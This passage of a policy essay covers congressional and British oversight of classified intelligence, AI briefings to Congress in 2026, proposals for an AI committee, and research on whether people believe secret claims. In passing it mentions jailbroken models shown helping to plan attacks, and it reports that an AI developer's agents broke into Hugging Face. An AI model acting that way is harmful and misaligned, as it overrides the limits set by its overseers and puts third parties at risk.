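1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest and notifies the president.
2. The president has five days to object personally in writing, and must certify that the danger outweighs the public's interest in knowing.
3. If he objects, the committee can refer the question to the whole Senate, which debates it in a closed session.
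4. The Senate votes to release the information, keep it secret or send the matter back to the committee.

The Senate appears never to have overridden a president this way. The closest precedent predates the rule. In November 1975, over President Gerald Ford's objections, Church's committee published its report on assassination plots after the Senate had met in secret and adjourned without voting.

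Committees usually bargain instead. In April 2014 the Senate committee voted to ask for the release of a summary of its study of CIA detention and torture. The full study ran to more than 6,000 pages. The public got the summary, about 500 pages, that December, after months of argument about what to black out. The unused procedure may have strengthened the senators' position in those talks, but it is hard to know.

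The House committee used its own version of the rule in 2018. Its Republican majority voted to release a memo accusing the FBI of misusing surveillance against a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and at first refused to release the Democrats' reply at the same time. The FBI said it had grave concerns about what the memo left out. Trump, who benefited from the memo, did not object to its release, but he did object to the reply, which came out three weeks after the memo with parts removed. So the procedure worked easily when the president wanted the secret released, but it is least needed in such cases.

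A legislator can also read a secret aloud. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. But the Senate can censure a member who does this, remove him from the committee or expel him. A member who has spent years earning access to secrets would be giving it up for one disclosure.

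### Britain's committee and the prime minister

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then votes on its own members. The committee elects its chair. Ministers can refuse to give it information they consider too sensitive. In 2018 the committee cut short its inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because Theresa May's government would not let it question certain intelligence officers.

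The committee must send each report to the prime minister before publishing it. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee must remove anything that the prime minister, after consulting it, considers harmful to the agencies' work. Parliament has no equivalent of the Senate's vote. But every report must state whether the committee has left anything out on these grounds, and asterisks show readers where. American agencies could easily copy this sensible rule, and it would have helped readers of the CIA's 2002 white paper on Iraq.

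The prime minister can also control when a report appears. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson on October 17, 2019. Its chair, Dominic Grieve, said such reports normally came back within ten working days, but Johnson did not clear this one before the general election in December. A new committee then had to be appointed, which took until the following July. After one of the new members, Julian Lewis, won the chair with opposition votes against the government's preferred candidate, Johnson's party expelled him from its parliamentary group.

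The report came out on July 21, 2020, nine months after Johnson received it. Its most embarrassing finding was that the government had not tried to find out whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Publishing that finding before the election would not have exposed an informant.

### The Iraq estimate that few senators read

Before voting on war with Iraq in October 2002, every US senator could read the full classified intelligence estimate, including the dissents missing from the public white paper. Officials who guarded the copies later told the Washington Post that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. The exact number is disputed because other senators later said they had read it too.

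Their reasons were probably ordinary. They had to read the 90 pages in a secure room, usually without the aides who normally summarize such documents for them. Elections were a month away. Many had also heard briefings and may have thought they knew what was in the document.

Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did read the estimate. He urged his colleagues to look at the classified reports and voted against the war, which the Senate authorised by 77 votes to 23. Classification limited what he could tell voters about how the estimate differed from the white paper. Giving legislators access was not enough in 2002, because most did not use it and those who did could not easily explain what they had learned.

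### Ron Wyden's warnings

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the same committee, had the second problem for years. On May 26, 2011, while the Senate debated whether to extend parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, he warned that the government had secretly interpreted the law in a way the public would not expect. When Americans found out, he said, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." He could not reveal the interpretation. The Senate passed the extension that day by 72 votes to 23.

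That section of the law let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had accepted that this could mean the records of nearly every telephone call in the country, because investigators might later need to search them. Someone reading the law would assume it meant only the records of suspects and the people around them.

Wyden tried to get an official to admit this in public. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper answered. "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question the day before and knew the answer was false, but he could not say so without revealing the programme. In June, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting the records in bulk, and Clapper apologised for an answer he called "clearly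 erroneous".

Later reviews supported most of what Wyden had said. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law did not allow the programme, and Congress ended it the next month.

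Defenders of the system can fairly say that judges had approved the programme and that the committees knew about it. Most of the committee's members supported it. But the legal interpretation was not an intelligence source or method, so the government could have told the public how it read the word "relevant" and still kept its targets secret. Officials were right that explaining the law would reveal the programme, but voters needed the explanation for the same reason.

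Wyden did win one small disclosure. In July 2012 the director's office cleared him to say publicly that the secret court had, at least once, found some surveillance unreasonable under the Constitution. A member can therefore sometimes get a short, accurate finding declassified through patient negotiation. Warner could have tried this before the June hearing, although Wyden's experience suggests he might have waited a long time.

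### What Congress learned about AI in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models in separate classified sessions, according to Anews, a Turkish outlet relaying a report by Axios. The briefings were among the first the two companies had given Congress on the cyber threat from their models. At another session that month, members watched demonstrations of jailbroken models that could help plan a school shooting or a bombing. "These models are very powerful," said Representative August Pfluger, who found it very scary.

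Such demonstrations are vivid, but legislators also need a failure rate and a comparison with other tools. OpenAI and Anthropic know their models better than any official, but when they brief legislators, they also have products to sell and regulations to influence.

Senators held a classified session on AI with Pentagon officials as early as July 2023. It seems to have changed few minds. In Fox News' *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of ‘existential’ threat* (2023), Chuck Schumer calls it "eye-opening", Joni Ernst feels good about the country's position and Tim Kaine is no more worried than before. Voters could learn from these remarks how the senators felt, but almost nothing about the evidence.

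Schumer, the Democratic leader, then organised nine private AI forums with executives, researchers and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never released a full public record of the forums. They also think the secrecy helped to stall legislation, but this is harder to show because many bills that get public hearings stall too. Their complaint about the record is stronger, because the forums dealt with policy and there was no obvious security reason to close them.

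On September 14, 2026, Schumer asked the Trump administration for a classified briefing for all senators. FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that he wanted it to cover how the government tests frontier models, how it keeps advanced chips from China, and how it would protect hospitals, power grids and other services from AI-enabled attacks. He noted that the testing framework was still secret. Two days later, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do".

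There is no public sign that the briefing took place. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) still described it in late November only as something Schumer had called for. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two other Democratic senators were pressing officials in early October about the industry's influence on the framework. Leaders of a minority party can ask for a briefing but have little power to compel one.

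Schumer might have learned little even if officials had come. That same month a Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, gave senators a classified briefing on defence strategy, as the law required. Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called it "just sort of dodge and punt" in Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, while fellow Republican Jim Banks said it had answered all his questions. The committee's chairman would not discuss it. The public could not tell whether Colby had evaded the questions or Cramer had expected too much.

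Some legislators made more progress with unclassified questions. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, after the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI replied that it had already published a detailed report on the incident, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Hawley and any outside engineer could dispute that report in public.

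In November, House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of its 26 founders were Republicans and that it planned to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief members. The caucus could help members who sit on none of the relevant committees, but it is a voluntary group that cannot issue subpoenas, and joining it doesn't entitle anyone to see an NSA test.

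### Would a dedicated AI committee help?

In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate committee on AI, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. After the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, took up the idea in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader. He wanted a committee with "the power and resources" to keep pace with AI. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. The other, Chuck Schumer, won by 38 votes to 12 on December 1, according to WPXI's *Schumer defeats Van Hollen to remain Senate Democratic leader*. Schumer has promised an ambitious AI agenda but has not committed to a new committee.

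Other senators were cautious. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from his committee and others made no sense. Wyden said he would want to see the specifics, and he is right to, because Hickenlooper's letter mentions neither access to classified evidence nor a right to publish findings. Without those, the select committee could hold useful public hearings but could not check whether secret evidence justified a restriction.

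The Senate can create its own committee by resolution, without the House or the president. A joint committee needs the approval of both chambers. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that Warner and two colleagues also support a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department. Creating that board would require a law, which Trump could veto, and the board would be part of the department that issued the June order. It might improve the government's own tests, but Congress would still need someone to check them.

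The committee would first need technical staff. Rockefeller's letter shows why, and the problem persists. Senate staff could use three basic chatbots in September, but the Senate had not authorised tools that carry out tasks on their own, such as Claude Code and Codex, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). The Senate has a fair reason to keep such tools away from its private files, but it could still give a few engineers separate computers to try them on.

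Van Hollen also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Some of its work was classified, including parts of a sceptical study of the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. The office published the study in 1988 after a long dispute with the Pentagon, leaving out chapters that the Pentagon would not clear. People outside government could still see from it why the office's experts doubted that the system's software would work. A small office like this, whose staff already held clearances, could serve Congress much as a standing cleared panel would, with the added advantage that legislators could demand documents for it.

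The staff would also need the test data. Warner heard about Mythos from a general, who was presumably passing on someone else's account. An engineer working for the committee should be able to read the model's inputs and answers, count the failed attempts and question the people who ran the test. A law could require agencies to hand over this record within a week of restricting a model. Colby's briefing suggests that some officials would comply as little as possible, so the committee would need subpoenas and a Senate willing to hold up money or nominations. Courts would be too slow to settle most disputes about access.

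The right to publish is harder to design. Under the present rules, a majority of the committee has to agree even to begin the process. On a new committee of eleven, any four members could have the right to publish a short statement of their conclusion. The agency would first have ten days to remove specific secrets, but not the conclusion itself, and the other members could answer in the same document. A legislator in Wyden's position could then write that the government was reading a law far more broadly than its words suggested, and to remove that sentence the agency would have to show which secret it revealed.

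Agencies would object that they would share less with a committee whose minority could publish. This is a serious drawback, so the right to publish should cover conclusions but not names, documents or inputs that still work. Partisanship is a bigger worry. The president's opponents might dissent from everything, and the public would soon ignore them. The House memos of 2018 were partisan, but readers were still better off with both than with the majority's alone. A dissent would carry more weight if members of the president's own party signed it, and so would an endorsement from his opponents.

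Finally, the committee should have to publish a finding within, say, 30 days of any restriction that rests on secret evidence. Otherwise its members could keep putting off an awkward conclusion. After Warner's remark, it might have published a finding like this invented one: "We have read the full record of the test. Mythos found serious flaws in most of the systems tested. It exploited two of them with help from the testers, who gave it access that an outside attacker would lack. Three members think the result overstates the danger." Voters would learn more from this, and an enemy less, than from hearing that Mythos had broken into almost everything.

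Before a vote, the committee should also publish the names of the members who have read the evidence. This would reveal no secrets, and it would give busy senators a reason to visit the secure room. With such a list in 2002, voters could have asked their senators why they were about to authorise a war without reading the 90 pages of evidence.

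## Whether people believe claims they cannot check

Most people will never read a classified test of an AI model. At best, they will hear someone who has seen it or heard about it call the result alarming, as Senator Warner did, and they will have to decide how much to believe. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how people react to such claims. Whether people should believe them is a separate question that depends mostly on how often officials make such claims when there is no threat.

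### The secrecy heuristic

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether people use secrecy as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, for judging the quality of information. In the first of its three experiments, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervening and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to the Lowy Institute. The researchers told some participants that the first paper had been classified and told others that the second had been. Richey (2013) reports in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* that, on a scale from 1 to 11, participants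 rated the information 7.46 on average when they thought it had been secret and 6.93 when they thought it had been public. The secret label therefore raised ratings only slightly, by about half a point.

In the third experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some were told that it had been secret until recently, and others that it had always been public. The researchers write in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that the first group found the memo more useful, important and accurate. That group also thought the officials who relied on it had acted more wisely. Ratings of the information and of the decision were moderately correlated (0.41). The significance level Richey gives for this correlation would fit a sample of only about 50 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

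Dick Heuer, a veteran writer on intelligence analysis, objected in the comments on Richey's article that nobody had shown this preference to be a mistake. He argued that a classified report might well be more accurate than a newspaper story about the same event. He is right that the experiments can't settle this. They show that the label changes people's opinion of a text, but the label could be a reasonable clue if secret reports are usually better. It is a less reliable clue when officials classify too much, as most people who have studied the system think they do.

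These experiments also differ greatly from an order against an AI model. The participants could read the documents and judge the arguments, but someone who hears that a model is dangerous for classified reasons knows only that the reasons are classified.

### When secrecy doesn't help

Other experiments also suggest that a little secrecy can reassure people. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) describes two experiments on nationally representative samples, in which messages from anonymous officials raised support for covert action more than attributable messages did. People seem to have inferred from the anonymous messages that the operation was succeeding. The effect did not depend on party. Several explanations for the June 2026 order against Anthropic also came from unnamed officials, but switching off a commercial product is very different from a covert strike, and there was no success for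 the public to infer.

But people dislike secrecy in itself. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* tested different official reasons for holding talks in secret. Participants disliked secrecy in general, but minded it less when the stated reason was to protect sensitive information or make agreement more likely, and more when it was to protect the government from criticism at home. Myrick's three experiments on covert action, in *Why So Secretive?*, found some dislike of secrecy, but people cared much more about whether the operation worked.

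How much people want disclosed also depends on the type of threat. In two surveys described in *Terrorist threats, information disclosures, consumer sovereignty*, a majority wanted the government to fully disclose threats to commercial airlines, even if disclosure hurt the industry. But a majority would let officials withhold details of threats to buildings and the financial system if publishing them might compromise future investigations. A passenger can decide not to fly, which may explain the difference. If so, people might want more detail about an AI model they use at work than about one that only a few laboratories have.

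The secrecy heuristic conflicts most with how people respond to speakers they distrust. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey about alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine. They first measured participants' beliefs about Russia and how much they trusted the United States and the International Criminal Court. They then told some participants that the United States had accused Russia of the crimes, others that the court had, and a control group neither.

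On average, the American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia had committed war crimes, less willing to support sanctions, and less trusting of the United States as a source. The court's accusation tended to move opinion in the opposite direction. Many of its effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but it did raise trust in the court.

The secrecy heuristic may be real but too weak to overcome distrust, which would reconcile these results. Travers and colleagues asked about the quality of old documents on disputes that few participants probably cared about, whereas Chaudoin and Lim asked about a current war and named an accuser whom many participants already distrusted.

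The 2022 disclosures about Russia's invasion plans are harder to learn from because there was no control group. Riemer (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, credits them with helping to establish the image of Putin as the aggressor and to unite the countries opposing him, though they did not deter the invasion. This may be right, but the invasion itself would have persuaded many people that Putin was the aggressor. Officials evidently thought the disclosures had worked, because according to Lawfare, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to receive one or two requests a month to lower the classification of intelligence and now receives them daily.

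Research on cyberattacks is closer to the AI case, since the evidence is technical and governments keep much of it secret. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found that when people aren't sure who carried out an attack, they rely on what they already think of the suspected country. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* found that Americans were polarised about such claims, particularly about the threat from Russia.

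None of these experiments asked about a dangerous AI model, so any prediction from them is a guess. They don't support a numerical estimate, but it seems fairly clear that a secret claim about a model will probably convince people who already trust the government and may make others more suspicious. *Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2020) includes a 2018 survey in which 59% of 1,000 Americans said the intelligence agencies played a vital role. That figure is old, and it is weak evidence of how people would choose between an agency and a company whose product they use every day.

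### Being persuaded and being justified

All of these experiments measure whether a claim persuades people, which can differ from whether they have good reason to believe it. How much a secret claim should change someone's mind depends on how likely officials would be to make it if the threat were real, compared with if it were not.

Suppose 100 AI models are each suspected of posing a grave threat, and 20 of them do. Before anyone says anything, the chance that any one model poses the threat is 20%. Suppose also that officials claim to have secret proof for 90% of the real threats and 30% of the other models. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

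- They make 18 true claims (90% of 20).
- They make 24 false claims (30% of 80).
- That is 42 claims in total, of which 18 are true, so a claim raises the chance from 20% to about 43%.

Someone who hears the claim should think the threat is much more likely to be real than they did before, but should still put the probability slightly below 50%.

Suppose an independent checker examines all 100 models and endorses 16 of the 20 real threats (80%) and 4 of the other 80 models (5%). Sixteen of its 20 endorsements are correct, so its endorsement alone raises the chance that a model is a real threat from 20% to 80%.

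The checker misses more real threats than the officials do, but its warnings are much stronger evidence of a threat because it raises so few false alarms. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Who makes the claim | How often if the threat is real | How often if it isn't | Chance of a threat after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Officials who never miss a threat | 100% | 30% | 45% |
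| Officials with few false alarms | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| Independent checker | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Checker who approves too easily | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The result depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, so officials who stress how thorough they are and how few threats they miss are emphasizing the number that matters less.

The same arithmetic can describe someone who trusts secret evidence too much. If she hears the officials' claim and puts the chance that the threat is real at 60%, she is treating their false-alarm rate as 15% when it is really 30%. She is more confident than the evidence justifies, even if the threat turns out to be real.

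An accusation based on secret evidence could also backfire without anyone being irrational, if people distrust the government making it. Suppose a citizen thinks that officials publish good evidence when they have it and plead secrecy mostly when they don't. He might expect them to claim secret proof for 30% of real threats and 60% of imaginary ones. If he initially thought a threat had a 20% chance of being real, the claim should lower his estimate to about 11%. He may be wrong about the officials, but they can't correct him by making more secret claims.

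The prior probability of the threat also matters, because claims about rare and extreme dangers need much better evidence than claims about common ones. If only 1 model in 100 posed the threat, the officials' claim would raise the chance that a given model did to about 3%, and the checker's endorsement would raise it to about 14%.

When the harm would be grave, a 43% chance of a real threat is a good argument for a temporary restriction. If missing a real threat is ten times as bad as restricting a harmless model, it makes sense to act whenever the chance is above about 9%. But the prior of 20% was already above that threshold, so the secret proof made no difference to the decision. Officials who rely on this argument should make it openly, because it would justify restricting all 100 models.

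### Honest error and interest

Officials may make a false claim by mistake or because it serves their interests. An analyst may trust a bad source, or a tester may assume that a model can exploit a flaw when it has only found it. An official may want to win a budget, hurt a company or justify a decision already made. The Iraq summaries of 2002 suffered from honest errors in the intelligence, and their wording made the case look stronger. Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of false claim apart, but different remedies work on each.

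Suppose that honest error accounts for 10 percentage points of the officials' 30% false-alarm rate and self-interest for the other 20. If penalties for misleading the public stopped all the self-interested false claims, a claim would raise the chance that the threat is real to 69% instead of 43%. Penalties do much less about honest error, because people don't know when they are making a mistake, though they might check more carefully. Penalties can also frighten officials into keeping quiet. If they also cut the share of real threats that officials report from 90% to 70%, the chance after a claim would be 64%. A claim would still be better evidence than it was without penalties, but officials would fail to warn about 6 of the 20 real threats instead of 2.

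It would be fairer to penalise officials for misdescribing their evidence, for example by saying that a test succeeded when it had failed nine times in ten, than for giving warnings that don't come true. King's College London's *Why are governments sharing intelligence on the Ukraine war with the public* notes that a warning can prevent the act it predicts. Punishing every warning that didn't come true would therefore punish some of the most useful ones.

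Disclosing the evidence later can reduce both exaggeration and error. An official who expects critics to read the test record in 90 days has less to gain from exaggerating, and an agency that sees where it went wrong can correct its methods. Disclosure helps little if it comes after the official has left office or if the agency chooses what to release. War on the Rocks also raises the worry that disclosure will make advisers less candid. That is a reason to delay releasing their private advice, but not to withhold a count of how often a model's safeguards failed.

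Of the three, only independent checkers can stop a false claim before the government acts on it. They catch self-serving claims if they have nothing to gain from agreeing, and honest errors if they can repeat the test. But a checker who reads only the file that officials prepared may repeat their mistake. In the example, an endorsement would raise the chance that the claim is true from 43% to about 92%, provided the officials and the checker tend to make different mistakes. If the checker copies the officials' conclusion, the chance stays at 43%.

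A checker's refusal to endorse a claim should also affect whether people believe it. If the checker examined a model after officials had made their claim and declined to endorse it, the chance that the claim was true would fall from 43% to about 14%. The public benefits only if the checker may announce the refusal. If the system published endorsements but withheld refusals, people would believe many claims that its own experts had rejected.

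There is some evidence that people listen to outsiders who check official claims. In survey experiments, *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) found that commercial satellite images, which private groups can publish without a government's permission, strengthened or weakened the effect of official statements, depending on what the images showed. After President Trump announced in 2018 that there was no longer a nuclear threat from North Korea, for example, such images helped outsiders identify 13 hidden missile bases. Agreement between political opponents may also help. *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* found that people were more willing to support a range of retaliatory measures when both parties backed the claim about who was responsible for a cyberattack.

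Officials can also help people judge how much to believe them by saying how sure they are. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports a survey experiment in which support for retaliation depended partly on how certain the attacker's identity was. Intelligence agencies already grade their evidence. The Admiralty Code rates the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of what it reports. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe the code as widely used in defence and security since the 1940s. An official could often publish both grades without identifying the source.

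### Why secret experts are different

One objection is that citizens already rely on experts. Few patients read the trials of the drugs they take, and hardly anyone could check the engineering of a bridge. If people accept expert claims about drugs and bridges without examining them, it may seem odd to demand more from an intelligence agency that has tested an AI model.

Other experts can challenge a claim when the evidence for it is published. If an engineer closes a bridge because of cracks in its supports and publishes her measurements, a rival engineer can measure the cracks again, and a contractor who loses money from the closure has a strong reason to hire one. Drivers can believe her without understanding the measurements if they know that people who could have found a mistake were free to look for it and would have said so.

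Outside scrutiny can make a published claim much stronger evidence, even for someone who never reads it. Suppose the same officials, who make false claims about 30% of harmless models, publish their tests, and ten outside experts each have a 20% chance of spotting a false claim and saying so. If the experts work independently, a false claim gets past all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If we assume for simplicity that they never challenge a true claim, an unchallenged claim raises the chance of a threat from 20% to about 87%. The same claim made in secret raises it to only 43%, because the experts have no tests to examine and their silence is therefore not evidence that the claim is true.

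Real experts are less independent than this. They learn the same methods and may share the same blind spots, and many of those who can test advanced AI models work for companies with a stake in the results. Some published claims go unchecked because checking is expensive or dull. But anyone who doubts a published claim can at least start checking it, whereas a specialist without a clearance who doubts a secret claim has to hope that someone with one had the same doubt and was allowed to say so.
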